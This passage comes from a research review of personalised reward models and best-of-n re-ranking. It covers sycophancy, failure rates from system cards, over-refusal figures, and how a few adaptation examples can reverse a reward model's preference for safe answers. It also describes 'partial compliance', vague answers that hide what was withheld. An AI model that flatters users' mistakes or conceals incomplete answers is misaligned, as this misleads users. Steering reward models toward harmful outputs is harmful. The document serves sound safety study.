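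Hong and colleagues also add a training penalty that keeps the reward model from becoming too certain. It pulls the estimated probability towards 50%, but less strongly as the number of examples grows. With the setting they used for most of these tests, the loss after one example is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of about 92%. After 16 examples, it is lowest at about 99.4%. The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is harmful, so it limits the model's confidence without changing which answer it prefers.

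In a milder experiment, closer to what real users might do, Hong and colleagues used RM-Bench, another public test. They mixed examples of requests that a language model should answer with examples of requests it should refuse, in different proportions. With a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on requests it should answer ranged from roughly 20% to 100% depending on the mixture, while accuracy on requests it should refuse stayed between about 75% and 100%. Examples that only favoured answering therefore made the model misjudge up to about a quarter of the requests it should refuse, which is a serious loss of accuracy but far from a reversal of its judgements.

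Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their model "could be steered to prefer harmful behaviors" and recommend safeguards that stay active whatever preferences it infers. How easily this could happen in a product depends on who picks the adaptation examples. If the developer picks them, the user may never see a pair in which one answer is dangerous. If the examples come from ratings that users give during their own conversations, users choose the subjects as well as the ratings.

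### Do ordinary tastes lean against safety?

Many people dislike being refused, and a handful of choices may not show whether a user objects only to needless refusals or to all refusals. A reward model adapted to that user could therefore learn to favour dangerous instructions, even though few users would intend to teach it that.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured this dislike in 480 people in the United States. Each participant put eight questions to a chatbot and was given a motive to imagine for each. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from somebody looking for material to offend a particular group. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, in five styles:

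- a direct refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offers related information instead
- "partial compliance", which speaks in general terms and leaves out anything the user could act on
- a full answer

Participants rated every answer on several seven-point scales, including helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been given. They liked direct refusals least. Partial compliance was the least disliked way of refusing, and it lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Motive made almost no difference overall, although people playing a malicious role resented a justified refusal more than people playing an innocent role resented an unjustified one. The style of an answer also affected what participants thought the chatbot should have done, even after accounting for motive. So a user's ratings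 may not reflect a settled view of what is right, and a reward model fitted to them would partly learn from whatever the chatbot happened to do.

Zheng and colleagues then had five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the same five styles. When the prompt included a malicious motive for an innocent-looking question, most of them switched from scoring full answers highest to scoring direct refusals or refusals with reasons highest. They often scored partial compliance lowest, although people preferred it to every other kind of refusal. On a second set of questions, which looked harmful even without a stated motive, the models' rankings differed, and two ranked full answers first whatever the motive.

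An adapted reward model that matched the participants' ratings would therefore often favour answering more than a standard one would. It might also reward honesty less. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and does not disclose that anything has been withheld. A reward model fitted to people who like such responses would learn to score a concealed refusal above an open one. Users might be just as safe, but they would be less likely to know that the answer was incomplete.

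The study doesn't show that people want harmful answers. The questions were neutrally worded and the researchers screened every answer for harmful content, so a participant who preferred the full answer was choosing, say, a list of old jokes over a refusal to give one. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character, and someone pretending to have a malicious motive may react differently from someone who has one.

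It is also unclear how much of this is due to personalisation. If nearly everybody dislikes refusals, a shared reward model trained on their ratings will also score refusals low. Personalisation adds the differences between users, but Zheng and colleagues report only averages, which don't show these differences. However, the standard reward models they tested favoured refusals when the motive was malicious, so those models' training must have included something that runs against the preferences of the people in this study. A new user's adaptation examples may not include anything similar.

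### What the weights allow

A user's dislike of refusals can lead a reward model to score unsafe answers higher, depending on how the developer lets the user's choices adjust the model. In the reward-feature model, a user's weights can be negative. If one of the learned features is high when an answer declines a dangerous request, a user who keeps marking down refusals will get a negative weight on that feature. The reward model will then score an answer higher for complying with the request.

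This is possible for almost any pair of answers. Let Δ₁, …, Δ_d be the unsafe answer's lead over the safe one on each of the d features. For a user with weights w₁, …, w_d, the unsafe answer's overall lead is

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_dΔ_d

If the two answers differ on even one feature, some set of weights makes this sum positive. For example, setting each weight equal to the corresponding Δ turns it into a sum of squares. So a developer who leaves the weights unrestricted can't rule out, from the features alone, that some user's reward model will rank the unsafe answer first.

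With LoRe, the design by Bose and colleagues, a developer can check all possible users on a given set of test pairs by checking a few components. Each user's weights are never negative and add up to one, so the unsafe answer's overall lead is a weighted average of its leads on the separate components and can't exceed the largest of them. If every component scores the safe answer higher, every user's reward model does too.

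The guarantee fails if even one component scores the unsafe answer higher, because a user can put all of their weight on that component. LoRe could easily learn such a component. It learns its components from raters' choices, and it needs separate components to represent opposite tastes because no user can give a component negative weight. If some raters reliably reward compliance with harmful requests, training may produce a component that does the same.

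If a reward model's weights can be negative, it can learn to penalise caution even from a user who doesn't dislike it. Suppose a reward model has two features, brevity and caution, and a user ranks pairs of cleaning tips. In every pair, the shorter answer leaves out the warning about mixing products, so it scores one unit higher on brevity and one unit lower on caution. The user always picks the shorter answer without thinking about the warnings. These pairs can't show which feature mattered, so a logistic regression that starts with both weights at zero and improves them step by step will give brevity a positive weight and caution a negative weight of the same size.

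If the fitting stops when the model predicts these choices with 90% probability, the odds in favour of the shorter answer are nine to one, and each feature contributes a factor of three. Given two answers of equal length, only one of which has the warning, the model will then give a 75% probability that the user prefers the one without it. Under LoRe's restriction, if the two features were its components, the best fit would put all the weight on brevity and none on caution. The two answers would then tie, so the reward model would no longer favour the warning but wouldn't penalise it either.

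Fine-tuning the network removes both limits. Dong and colleagues fitted their individual models by adding small trainable layers throughout the network, so a user's choices could change the features, including those that matter only for subjects the user never ranked. In a weighted-sum model, the network stays fixed while a new user's weights are fitted, so fitting can't erase anything the network has learned. The losses on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence about the reward-feature model, whose weakness is instead that its weights could be reversed. And keeping the network fixed helps only if its features capture safety. Barreto and colleagues trained theirs on simulated tastes for things like length and adverbs, which would do little to teach the features about safety.

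Hong and colleagues' model also keeps its network fixed while it adapts, but two examples still reversed its preferences because it had been trained to follow whatever standard the examples set. When they gave the same kind of examples to two ordinary reward models on RM-Bench, the examples didn't help. With 64 examples, average accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8% for one model and from 68.2% to 64.9% for the other. Reading examples as text is not enough to adapt a reward model, so Hong and colleagues' model seems to be easy to reverse because of the training that makes it adaptable.

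The weights in Cai and colleagues' model can be positive or negative, but the model starts each new user from shared weights and, in their experiments, adjusts them by a single small step. That should keep most users close to the shared starting point and make reversals less likely, but it does not rule them out. Cai and colleagues say that their framework does not explicitly enforce safety constraints.

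They also found that a few choices reveal little about a person. On PRISM, their model correctly predicted 65.3% of choices, against 64.4% for a single shared model. LoRe scored 63.0%, slightly below the shared model, though it had beaten a shared model by ten points in its own developers' test on PRISM. A version of their model with a different starting network correctly predicted only 37.9% of choices for the tenth of new users it served worst. Some of that is chance, since each user had only about three conversations to test on.

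A reward model trained on so little data can treat a chance feature of the examples as the person's preference. Cai and colleagues warn that a model trained only on a person's past feedback may overfit to those judgements and "amplify preference extremes". They also warn that narrow feedback makes the model more likely to learn shortcuts that raise the score without matching what the person wants. For example, the user who ranked the cleaning tips wanted shorter answers, but the resulting reward model gives lower scores to safety warnings.

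## What happens to accuracy, ethical quality and safety when answers are re-ranked?

The most direct evidence on how much a reward model's leanings matter in practice comes from experiments in which a language model writes several candidate answers and researchers use a score to select one. The best-known of these experiments used reward models that score answers the same way for every user. The experiments that selected answers for individual users measured accuracy, ethical quality or safety, but not all three.

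### Accuracy with a shared reward model

An early test concerned sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, re-ranked answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. This reward model was not personalised. It had learned from many people's judgements of which answers were helpful and from an AI model's judgements of which were harmless. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers from a "helpful-only" version of the older Claude 1.3, so the language model was not aligned in the full sense. They then let the reward model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 answers, and measured three kinds of sycophancy:

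- **Feedback:** whether comments on an argument become more favourable when the user says they like it.
- **Answers:** how much a user's tentative opinion changes the accuracy of answers to factual questions.
- **Mimicry:** whether an analysis of a poem repeats the user's mistake about who wrote it.

As the pool grew, sycophancy fell in answers and mimicry but, according to the researchers' summary on the Alignment Forum, rose in feedback. For comparison, they ran the same reward model with each conversation preceded by a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. It then consistently picked less sycophantic answers from the same language model. The pools therefore contained better answers that the reward model had not picked without the exchange.

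A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how often that can happen in a hard case. They collected 266 misconceptions, instructed the language model to agree with each one, and sampled 4,096 answers per misconception. Claude 2 judged whether an answer refuted the misconception. On average, re-ranking with the ordinary reward model reduced sycophancy, but for the most believable misconceptions it still selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which always prefers a truthful answer, ended up with a sycophantic one about 25% of the time.

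The ideal selector fails only when all 4,096 answers endorse the mistake. In the other 75% of cases, at least one answer was truthful, but the reward model selected a truthful answer in only about a third of those cases. An aligned model would write truthful drafts far more often than a model instructed to agree, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary use, but they do show that the user may not see a truthful draft even when the pool contains one.

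Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why re-ranking can make sycophancy either better or worse. They prove that selecting the best of n candidates changes how often any behaviour occurs by

change in rate = n × Cov(g, F^(n−1))

Here g is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, and F is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance over the model's answers, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The power n − 1 puts nearly all the weight on the top scores. With 40 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 27 times as likely to appear, one at the 90th percentile becomes about a third less likely, and one in the middle practically disappears. How often re-ranking picks a sycophantic answer therefore depends on how common sycophancy is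 among the few highest-scoring answers.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's tentative but wrong answer. Public reward models scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a different language model draft answers and selected the one with the highest score. Choosing from more drafts increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. Average sycophancy across all the questions can therefore fall even as it rises on about a third of them.

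None of these reward models was personalised either, and there is some reason to expect personalised ones to do worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer answers that share it. A reward model adapted to a user's ratings of their own conversations learns from exactly this kind of rating. In Sharma and colleagues' study, by contrast, the people who compared truthful and sycophantic answers were not the ones who held the misconceptions.

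A reward model's tendency to favour agreement also seems to depend on whose choices it learns from. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined existing collections of human choices. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the more agreeable answer was chosen 2.3 points less often. The two collections differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But if individual users differ in a similar way, personalised re-ranking would increase false agreement for some and reduce it for others.

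### Accuracy with individual profiles

In *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, a bachelor thesis from Delft University of Technology, Slanina (2026) measured accuracy when selecting answers for individuals. Slanina sampled eight answers to each prompt from LLaMA-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and picked the one that best suited a person's tolerance for offensive language. Meta released this model both with and without alignment training, and the thesis doesn't specify which version it used.

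Slanina compared four ways of scoring the candidate answers. Two use Detoxify, a classifier that rates a text for several types of toxicity, and choose the answer whose ratings are closest to a target for that person. One of these treats the types as independent, and the other corrects for their tendency to rise together. The remaining two use a large language model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rank all eight answers based on the person's profile. All four methods rank the same answers differently for different users, though none is a reward model trained on preference pairs.

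To test accuracy, Slanina used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and paired each with the profile of a randomly chosen person.

| How the answer was selected | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No re-ranking: one answer built from the most probable next words | 65.3% |
| Random pick from eight sampled answers | 58.4% |
| Classifier, types of toxicity treated as independent | 56.8% |
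| Classifier, corrected for correlation | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 67.9% |
| Ideal selector that finds a correct answer if there is one | 89.5% |

The two classifier methods do not measure whether an answer is true, and they did about as well as a random pick (the differences are within chance). The selection arithmetic predicts this result when scores are unrelated to whether an answer is a failure. Matching a random pick gives little protection here, because about four in ten of the sampled answers were wrong.

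Most of the loss in accuracy came from sampling and would have occurred without any personal profile. Sampling alone lowered accuracy from 65.3% to about 58%. Re-ranking is only useful if the drafts differ, so the language model has to choose its words partly at random, which leads to more mistakes. The safeguard argument omits this loss because it takes the pool of drafts as given. Slanina suggests sampling with less randomness when a question has a factual answer, which should recover some of the accuracy but would also leave less variety to choose from.

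The two judges picked correct answers more often than chance even though Slanina had told them to rank by toxicity alone. For example, the eight candidate answers to how many stars are on the American flag included 50, 51 and 13. The classifier methods chose 51 and 13, and both judges chose 50. So a capable judge may favour true answers without being told to, although with GPT-5.4 accuracy was still lower than that of a single unsampled answer.

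MMLU can show whether a preference for polite or blunt language lowers accuracy, but it can't show whether a personalised score favours answers that confirm the user's mistakes, because its questions don't come from a user with opinions about the answer.

### Ethical quality

The correct answer to a factual question, such as how many stars are on a flag, is the same for every user, but people disagree about whether a joke is offensive or a criticism unfair. If re-ranking gives someone a harsher answer than most people would want, that may be a failure or it may be what that person prefers.

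PRISM, the dataset on which Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, is useful for studying this problem because it links each prompt and rating to the person it came from. Slanina explains that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built it to document disagreement in human feedback. Participants rated language models' responses from 0 to 100, so researchers can estimate what someone dislikes from their past ratings, then compare a newly selected answer with the response that the same person preferred.

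Slanina built a profile for each participant by scoring the responses they had rated for six types of toxicity: general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. For each type c, the profile value is

w(c) = Σ (1 − R/100) × T(c) / Σ (1 − R/100)

where R is the participant's rating of a response, T(c) is the response's score for that type of toxicity, and the sums run over everything the participant rated. Disliked responses count most, so a high value should indicate someone who objects to that type of content.

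A high toxicity value may also just mean that the participant saw a lot of toxicity. If a participant gave every response the same rating, their value would equal the average toxicity of the responses they saw. Slanina acknowledges that the values mostly reflect exposure, though further checks showed a modest link with dislike, since participants with higher values tended to choose the less toxic of the responses on offer.

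The main experiment used 200 PRISM prompts, a quarter of them everyday questions and the rest on subjects such as violence, religion, politics and swearing. For each prompt, each of the four methods chose one of eight candidate answers using the profile of the person who had written the prompt. Slanina repeated the test with four random samples. The error was the average difference between the toxicity scores of the chosen answer and those of the response that person had preferred, so an answer could be wrong by being either too mild or too harsh.

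All four methods had a lower error than a single unselected answer. Slanina also ran them with an average profile in place of each participant's own, to see how much of the improvement came from personalisation. The table gives the reductions, calculated from the errors in the thesis.

| Method | Reduction in error, own profile | Reduction in error, average profile |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, types treated as independent | 28% | 32% |
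| Classifier, corrected for correlation | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 28% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 27% | 24% |

For three of the four methods, a profile shared by everyone produced most or all of the improvement. With both classifier methods, swapping a participant's profile for a random other participant's made no detectable difference to the average error. All four methods chose milder answers than participants had preferred. The re-ranking mostly selected less toxic answers for everyone.

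There is also some evidence of a personal effect. With the classifier method that treats the types as independent, reductions in toxicity tended to occur in the types marked as sensitive in a participant's own profile, with a median correlation of 0.51, compared with about 0.2 for random profiles. Slanina also counted how often the selected answer was more toxic than the participant's preferred response on a type to which they were sensitive. With the same method, this happened in 41.2% of cases with the participant's own profile and 44.5% with a random one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and Slanina turned to this measure because average error could not detect a personal effect. The judges showed no such difference. They changed 41% of their picks when given the average profile, but some would probably have changed anyway because the judges vary from run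 to run.

Slanina found that re-ranking had little effect on refusals, which made up 0.9% to 1.6% of selected answers, compared with about 1% without re-ranking. But the count covered only answers that opened with a standard refusal phrase, so it missed selected answers that avoided the question in friendlier words. For the prompt "how many would you kill?", the re-ranker passed over an answer saying that killing even one human being is always wrong and selected "I love everything about humanity", because the classifier gave the plain moral statement a much higher toxicity score.

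In another case, a participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour. The participant preferred a response that discussed the supporters' religious and moral beliefs. The re-ranker chose a vaguer answer with a much lower toxicity score. That answer said supporters "don't intend to prevent abortions from happening", which is plainly false of people who want a ban. A test that measures only toxicity would not detect this loss of accuracy.

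Toxicity scores are a poor measure of ethical quality because they respond to offensive words and can miss unethical advice that is politely worded, such as telling a tenant to paint over damp and lie to the landlord about it. Toxicity classifiers are also known to score minority dialects and mentions of identity inaccurately, and Slanina notes that this bias carries over into the profiles.

Measuring success by the participant's preferred response also makes the user the only judge. This suits questions of offence, because the person who reads a crude joke can best say whether it bothers them, but it doesn't suit advice that affects somebody else. If a tenant preferred the draft about painting over the damp, this measure would count choosing it as a success, because the landlord doesn't rate the responses. A fair test needs to judge matters that concern only the user by that user's own standard,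 and harm to other people by the same standard for every user.

### Safety

Researchers have not measured how often users would see unsafe answers when a personalised reward model re-ranks an aligned model's answers. Wachi and colleagues counted unsafe answers after re-ranking the same candidates with two reward models, neither of them personalised. One reward model raised the rate of unsafe answers and the other lowered it. Dong and colleagues, who measured the personalisation tax, and Hong and colleagues, who reversed a reward model's preference for safe answers, studied adapted reward models. However, they tested safety on ready-made pairs of answers, not on the answers an aligned model's users would have seen.

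Slanina's thesis comes closest to joining the two, since 50 of its prompts concerned violence, self-harm or threats. But it measured the answers' toxicity, not whether they were dangerous. Correct instructions for making a poisonous gas could get a very low toxicity score if they were politely worded.

Re-ranking reduced the error by 29% to 37% on those 50 provocative prompts, compared with 18% to 27% on everyday questions. Slanina attributes the larger reduction partly to the wider spread of toxicity scores among the candidate answers, which was about three times as large on the provocative prompts. If unsafe candidates also appear mainly in response to provocative prompts, the choice between candidates will matter most where a bad choice does the most harm.

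A reward model's accuracy on ready-made pairs of answers does not reliably predict how well it works in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak relationship between this accuracy and the performance of language models trained with the reward model. One reason, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Both studies concern training, but the same reason applies to re-ranking. Swapping two sound answers lowers a reward model's accuracy as much as ranking a dangerous answer first. Two reward models could therefore each rank 90% of pairs correctly, while one makes only harmless mistakes and the other regularly shows users unsafe answers.

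### How researchers test personalised selection

Most tests of personalised reward models would not detect such mistakes, because they measure how well an answer fits the user, not whether it is true or harmful. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of things that a particular user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that covered them and another that deliberately ignored them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

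The researchers wanted the two answers to differ in personal fit but not in general quality. Human annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5. On personal fit, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. On factual accuracy, the preferred answers averaged at least 4.9 and the rejected ones between 4.5 and 4.7. This is a sensible way to isolate personal fit, but it means the preferred answer is almost never the less accurate or more harmful one. A reward model that always ranked personal fit above accuracy could get a perfect score, so the test can't show what a model does when the two conflict.

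Ma and colleagues also tested selection directly. A very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote 16 candidate answers to each question, and six general-purpose reward models each picked one. A larger language model then judged the selected answers against the user's list of wishes. Such a small model must have made errors often, but the judge was not asked to look for them.

The comparison was meant to show that reward models with high scores on the benchmark also select answers well, but the evidence for this is weak. Spearman's correlation between the ranking by benchmark score and the ranking by selection was 0.26, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.09 for two older tests of personalisation, and the new benchmark's advantage was clearer on other measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But with six models, a correlation has to reach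 about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues point out that each model's score is based on hundreds of questions, which makes the individual scores precise but doesn't increase the number of models compared.

A later paper, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), studied larger pools and a different kind of scorer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 64 candidates for tasks such as headlines, paraphrased tweets, answers to personal questions and explanations of product recommendations. A small network then picked one, using the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and the candidate. The researchers trained the network to predict how closely a candidate matches what the user actually wrote.

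They measured the match with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. An ideal selector, which used the ROUGE-L scores themselves to choose, kept finding better matches as the number of candidates rose to 64. The best of four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of the available improvement, while the small network outperformed all four on each of the nine datasets. It also did so on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, which the researchers had not trained it to improve.

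Word overlap is a reasonable way to check whether a text resembles somebody's writing, but a poor way to check whether it is true. If the reference is "do not mix bleach with ammonia", the version "do mix bleach with ammonia" keeps five of the six words in order and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.91, while the correct paraphrase "never combine bleach and ammonia cleaners" gets 0.33. A selector that maximised this score would choose the dangerous sentence. Such mistakes matter less in headlines and tweets than in safety advice, but some of the datasets contain questions to which people want real answers. Ma, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that their evaluation relies on word overlap and leave a human study of style to future work.

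The ideal selector was still improving at 64 candidates, which also gives developers a reason to use larger pools. But larger pools raise the upper limit on how often users can see a failure, and the experiment didn't record failures.

This experiment also differed from the safeguard argument in that the language model had read part of the user's history before writing the candidate answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. If developers personalise the prompt as well as the ranking, the candidates may therefore include more failures before they are ranked, and testing only the selected answer wouldn't show whether the prompt or the ranking was responsible.

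### The missing experiment

A direct test of the safeguard claim would have an aligned model write a large set of drafts for each prompt and then re-rank the same drafts in several ways. Keeping the drafts fixed, as Slanina did, ensures that any difference in the results comes from the selection. The prompts would need to give each kind of failure a chance to occur:

- **Questions in which the user states a mistaken belief.** Bhattacharjee and colleagues' SycoDrift collection has 3,298 such messages, although some of the claims in it are matters of dispute or personal experience. Each message fits one of 953 invented users and has a label for whether the claim calls for correction.
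- **Requests for advice that affects someone outside the conversation**, such as the tenant's question about damp.
- **Requests from public tests of harmful behaviour**, like those that Wachi and colleagues used.
- **Everyday questions with a list of facts that no answer should leave out**, so that graders can detect a missing warning even when everything in the answer is true.

Real people would supply the adaptation examples, since invented users can't show which answers people actually like. Each person would supply thirty pairs, the number used in Barreto and colleagues' re-ranking test. Some participants should rank pairs on subjects unrelated to safety, to show whether ordinary tastes affect it. Others should rate answers from their own conversations, to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. A separate group could deliberately reward harmful answers, as a malicious user might.

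Comparing several selectors on the same drafts would separate the effect of personalisation from everything else.

| Selector | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random pick | The failure rate of the base model's samples |
| One reward model for all users | The effect of re-ranking in general |
| Reward model adapted to a different user | The effect of adaptation to somebody else's tastes |
| Reward model adapted to this user | The full effect of personalised re-ranking |
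| Ideal selectors that always avoid or always seek failures | The lowest and highest failure rates possible with these drafts |

A single unsampled answer would also be worth including, since in Slanina's test the sampling cost more accuracy than the selection did.

Users would judge which answers they like. Graders who don't know which selector picked an answer would score it separately for accuracy, effect on other people and safety. If the safeguard claim is right, users will prefer the answers chosen with their own reward model, and graders will find about as many failures in them as in random picks. The results should include each user's failure rate as well as the average, because the average could stay the same while answers became safer for some users and less safe for others.

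The researchers wouldn't have to draw new drafts for each pool size. Suppose they have M scored drafts for a prompt and want to know what would happen with pools of n. The draft in k-th place, counting from the lowest score, is the best of a random n with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 256 drafts and pools of 40, the highest-scoring draft would win 15.6% of the time, and the top 30 would account for more than 99% of wins. For each user, graders could therefore begin with the top 30 and leave most of the others unread.

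An aligned model's failures are rare, so the experiment would still have to be much larger than Slanina's, which had 200 prompts. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent answers from each selector to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 1%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 23,500 to distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%.

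## How does the answer depend on the failures the base model still has?

A developer who knows only that 1% of a base model's answers are failures can't tell how many failures re-ranking could show to users. The upper limit for each prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate on that prompt and n is the number of candidate answers, and very different rates on individual prompts can produce the same 1% average.

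### The same average with different limits

Suppose the base model generates 40 candidates for each prompt, and the worst possible reward model picks a failure whenever there is one among them. The table compares three ways of spreading the same failures over prompts. The last column gives the result for the best possible reward model, which picks a failure only when all 40 candidates are failures.

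| How the failures are spread | One unselected draft | Worst reward model, n = 40 | Best reward model, n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails in 1% of samples | 1% | 33.1% | about 0% |
| 2% of prompts fail in half of samples, the others never | 1% | 2.0% | about 0% |
| 1% of prompts fail in every sample, the others never | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When every prompt occasionally produces a failure, any pool has a one-in-three chance of containing one, so a bad reward model can select failures on any prompt. When all the failures come from 2% of prompts, a pool for one of those prompts almost certainly contains a failure, but the reward model cannot select one on the other 98%. When some prompts always fail, either all 40 responses in a pool are failures or none are, so re-ranking makes no difference. Intermediate patterns give intermediate limits. For example, if a tenth of prompts failed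 in a tenth of samples, the worst reward model would select a failure 9.9% of the time.

This is because the limit rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising a prompt's failure rate from 0 to 1% adds 33 points to its limit, but raising it from 50% to 51% adds practically nothing because a pool of 40 almost certainly already contains a failure. For a given average failure rate, the limit is therefore highest when all prompts have the same rate (a case of Jensen's inequality). Failures that are rare on each prompt but spread over many prompts give re-ranking the most room to select failures, and testers may overlook them because no single prompt looks bad.

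Testers can't distinguish these patterns with one sample per prompt, but they can with two. After one failure, a second sample for the same prompt will fail 1% of the time in the first row of the table, 50% in the second and 100% in the third. If testers sampled 10,000 prompts twice each, about 1, 50 or 100 prompts would fail both times.

### Failure rates on harmful requests

Developers publish averages of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, includes a test of single requests that are harmful or clearly break the company's usage policy. The prompts cover 16 subject areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports the share of responses that did not help with the requested harm, as one overall figure for each model and setting.

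One setting is the API, the interface other companies use to access the model, with no further instructions. The other is claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, where a system prompt (standing instructions given before each conversation) tells the model how to handle sensitive subjects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives the claude.ai result for Haiku 5.5, a smaller and slightly newer model. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

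| Model and setting | Harmful requests that the model helped with | Worst case at n = 40 if some prompts always fail | Worst case at n = 40 if all prompts fail equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API | 5.33% | 5.33% | 88.8% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.47% | 17.2% |
| Opus 5, API | 3.66% | 3.66% | 77.5% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 1.46% | 1.46% | 44.5% |
| Haiku 5.5, claude.ai | 0.29% | 0.29% | 11.0% |

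Given the published average for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, its worst-case failure rate could be about one in 200 harmful requests or one in six. All of these rates are for harmful requests, which most people rarely make, so failures would be a far smaller share of all answers. The tests also leave out the additional safeguards Anthropic runs in production, such as real-time monitoring.

The system prompt reduces Fable 5.1's failures by a factor of 11, so a company that adds personalised re-ranking to the API without that prompt starts from a much less reliable base model than claude.ai does, even though both use the same network.

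Fable 5.1's failures also seem to cluster by subject. On the API, its harmless rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 areas contain equal numbers of prompts, Fable 5.1 must be at least 13 points worse than Opus 5 in that area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a smaller decline, most of it from the same subject.

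Although the failures cluster by subject, the same prompt may not fail every time. In the typical failure Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 refuses the explicit request and then gives related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make an injection safer. Drafts of this kind probably vary in how much they add after the refusal. A reward model adapted to someone who likes detail, like Ana in the mould example, would tend to pick the draft that adds the most.

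### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Re-ranking could also correct the opposite mistake of refusing a harmless question because its subject is sensitive. A user who dislikes refusals would get an answer whenever at least one draft answers the question.

Current models leave few needless refusals to remove. On harmless prompts from the same 16 areas, Fable 5.1 refused none on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Opus 5 refused 0.47% on claude.ai. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.82%, down from 3.05% for its predecessor. With Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, a reward model that learned to rank refusals last could remove needless refusals from at most about one in 300 harmless requests, but might add failures to as many as one in six harmful ones. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of re-ranking, because people probably ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects much more often than they make harmful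 requests. Even so, it suggests that developers have less to gain than they once did from teaching a reward model that a user dislikes being refused.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a harder set of prompts, called "Production Benchmarks", drawn from real conversations in which OpenAI's existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The benchmarks measure how often the new model's response stays within OpenAI's safety policies. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use, so they can't serve as the value of p for ordinary users. The prompts are more useful for finding where selection could matter, since prompts that a model handles well only some of the time are likely to end up in such a collection.

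### Long conversations

A low failure rate on single requests may not carry over to whole conversations. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice (reported in Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

In Anthropic's child-safety tests on the API, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful requests but passed 84% of conversations, with a margin of error of six points. In the conversation test, another Claude model plays a user with a set persona, aim and tactics. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because one inappropriate response is enough to fail a conversation. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 passed every conversation.

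Progress on conversations is also uneven. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 improved in those last two areas but still has weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders.

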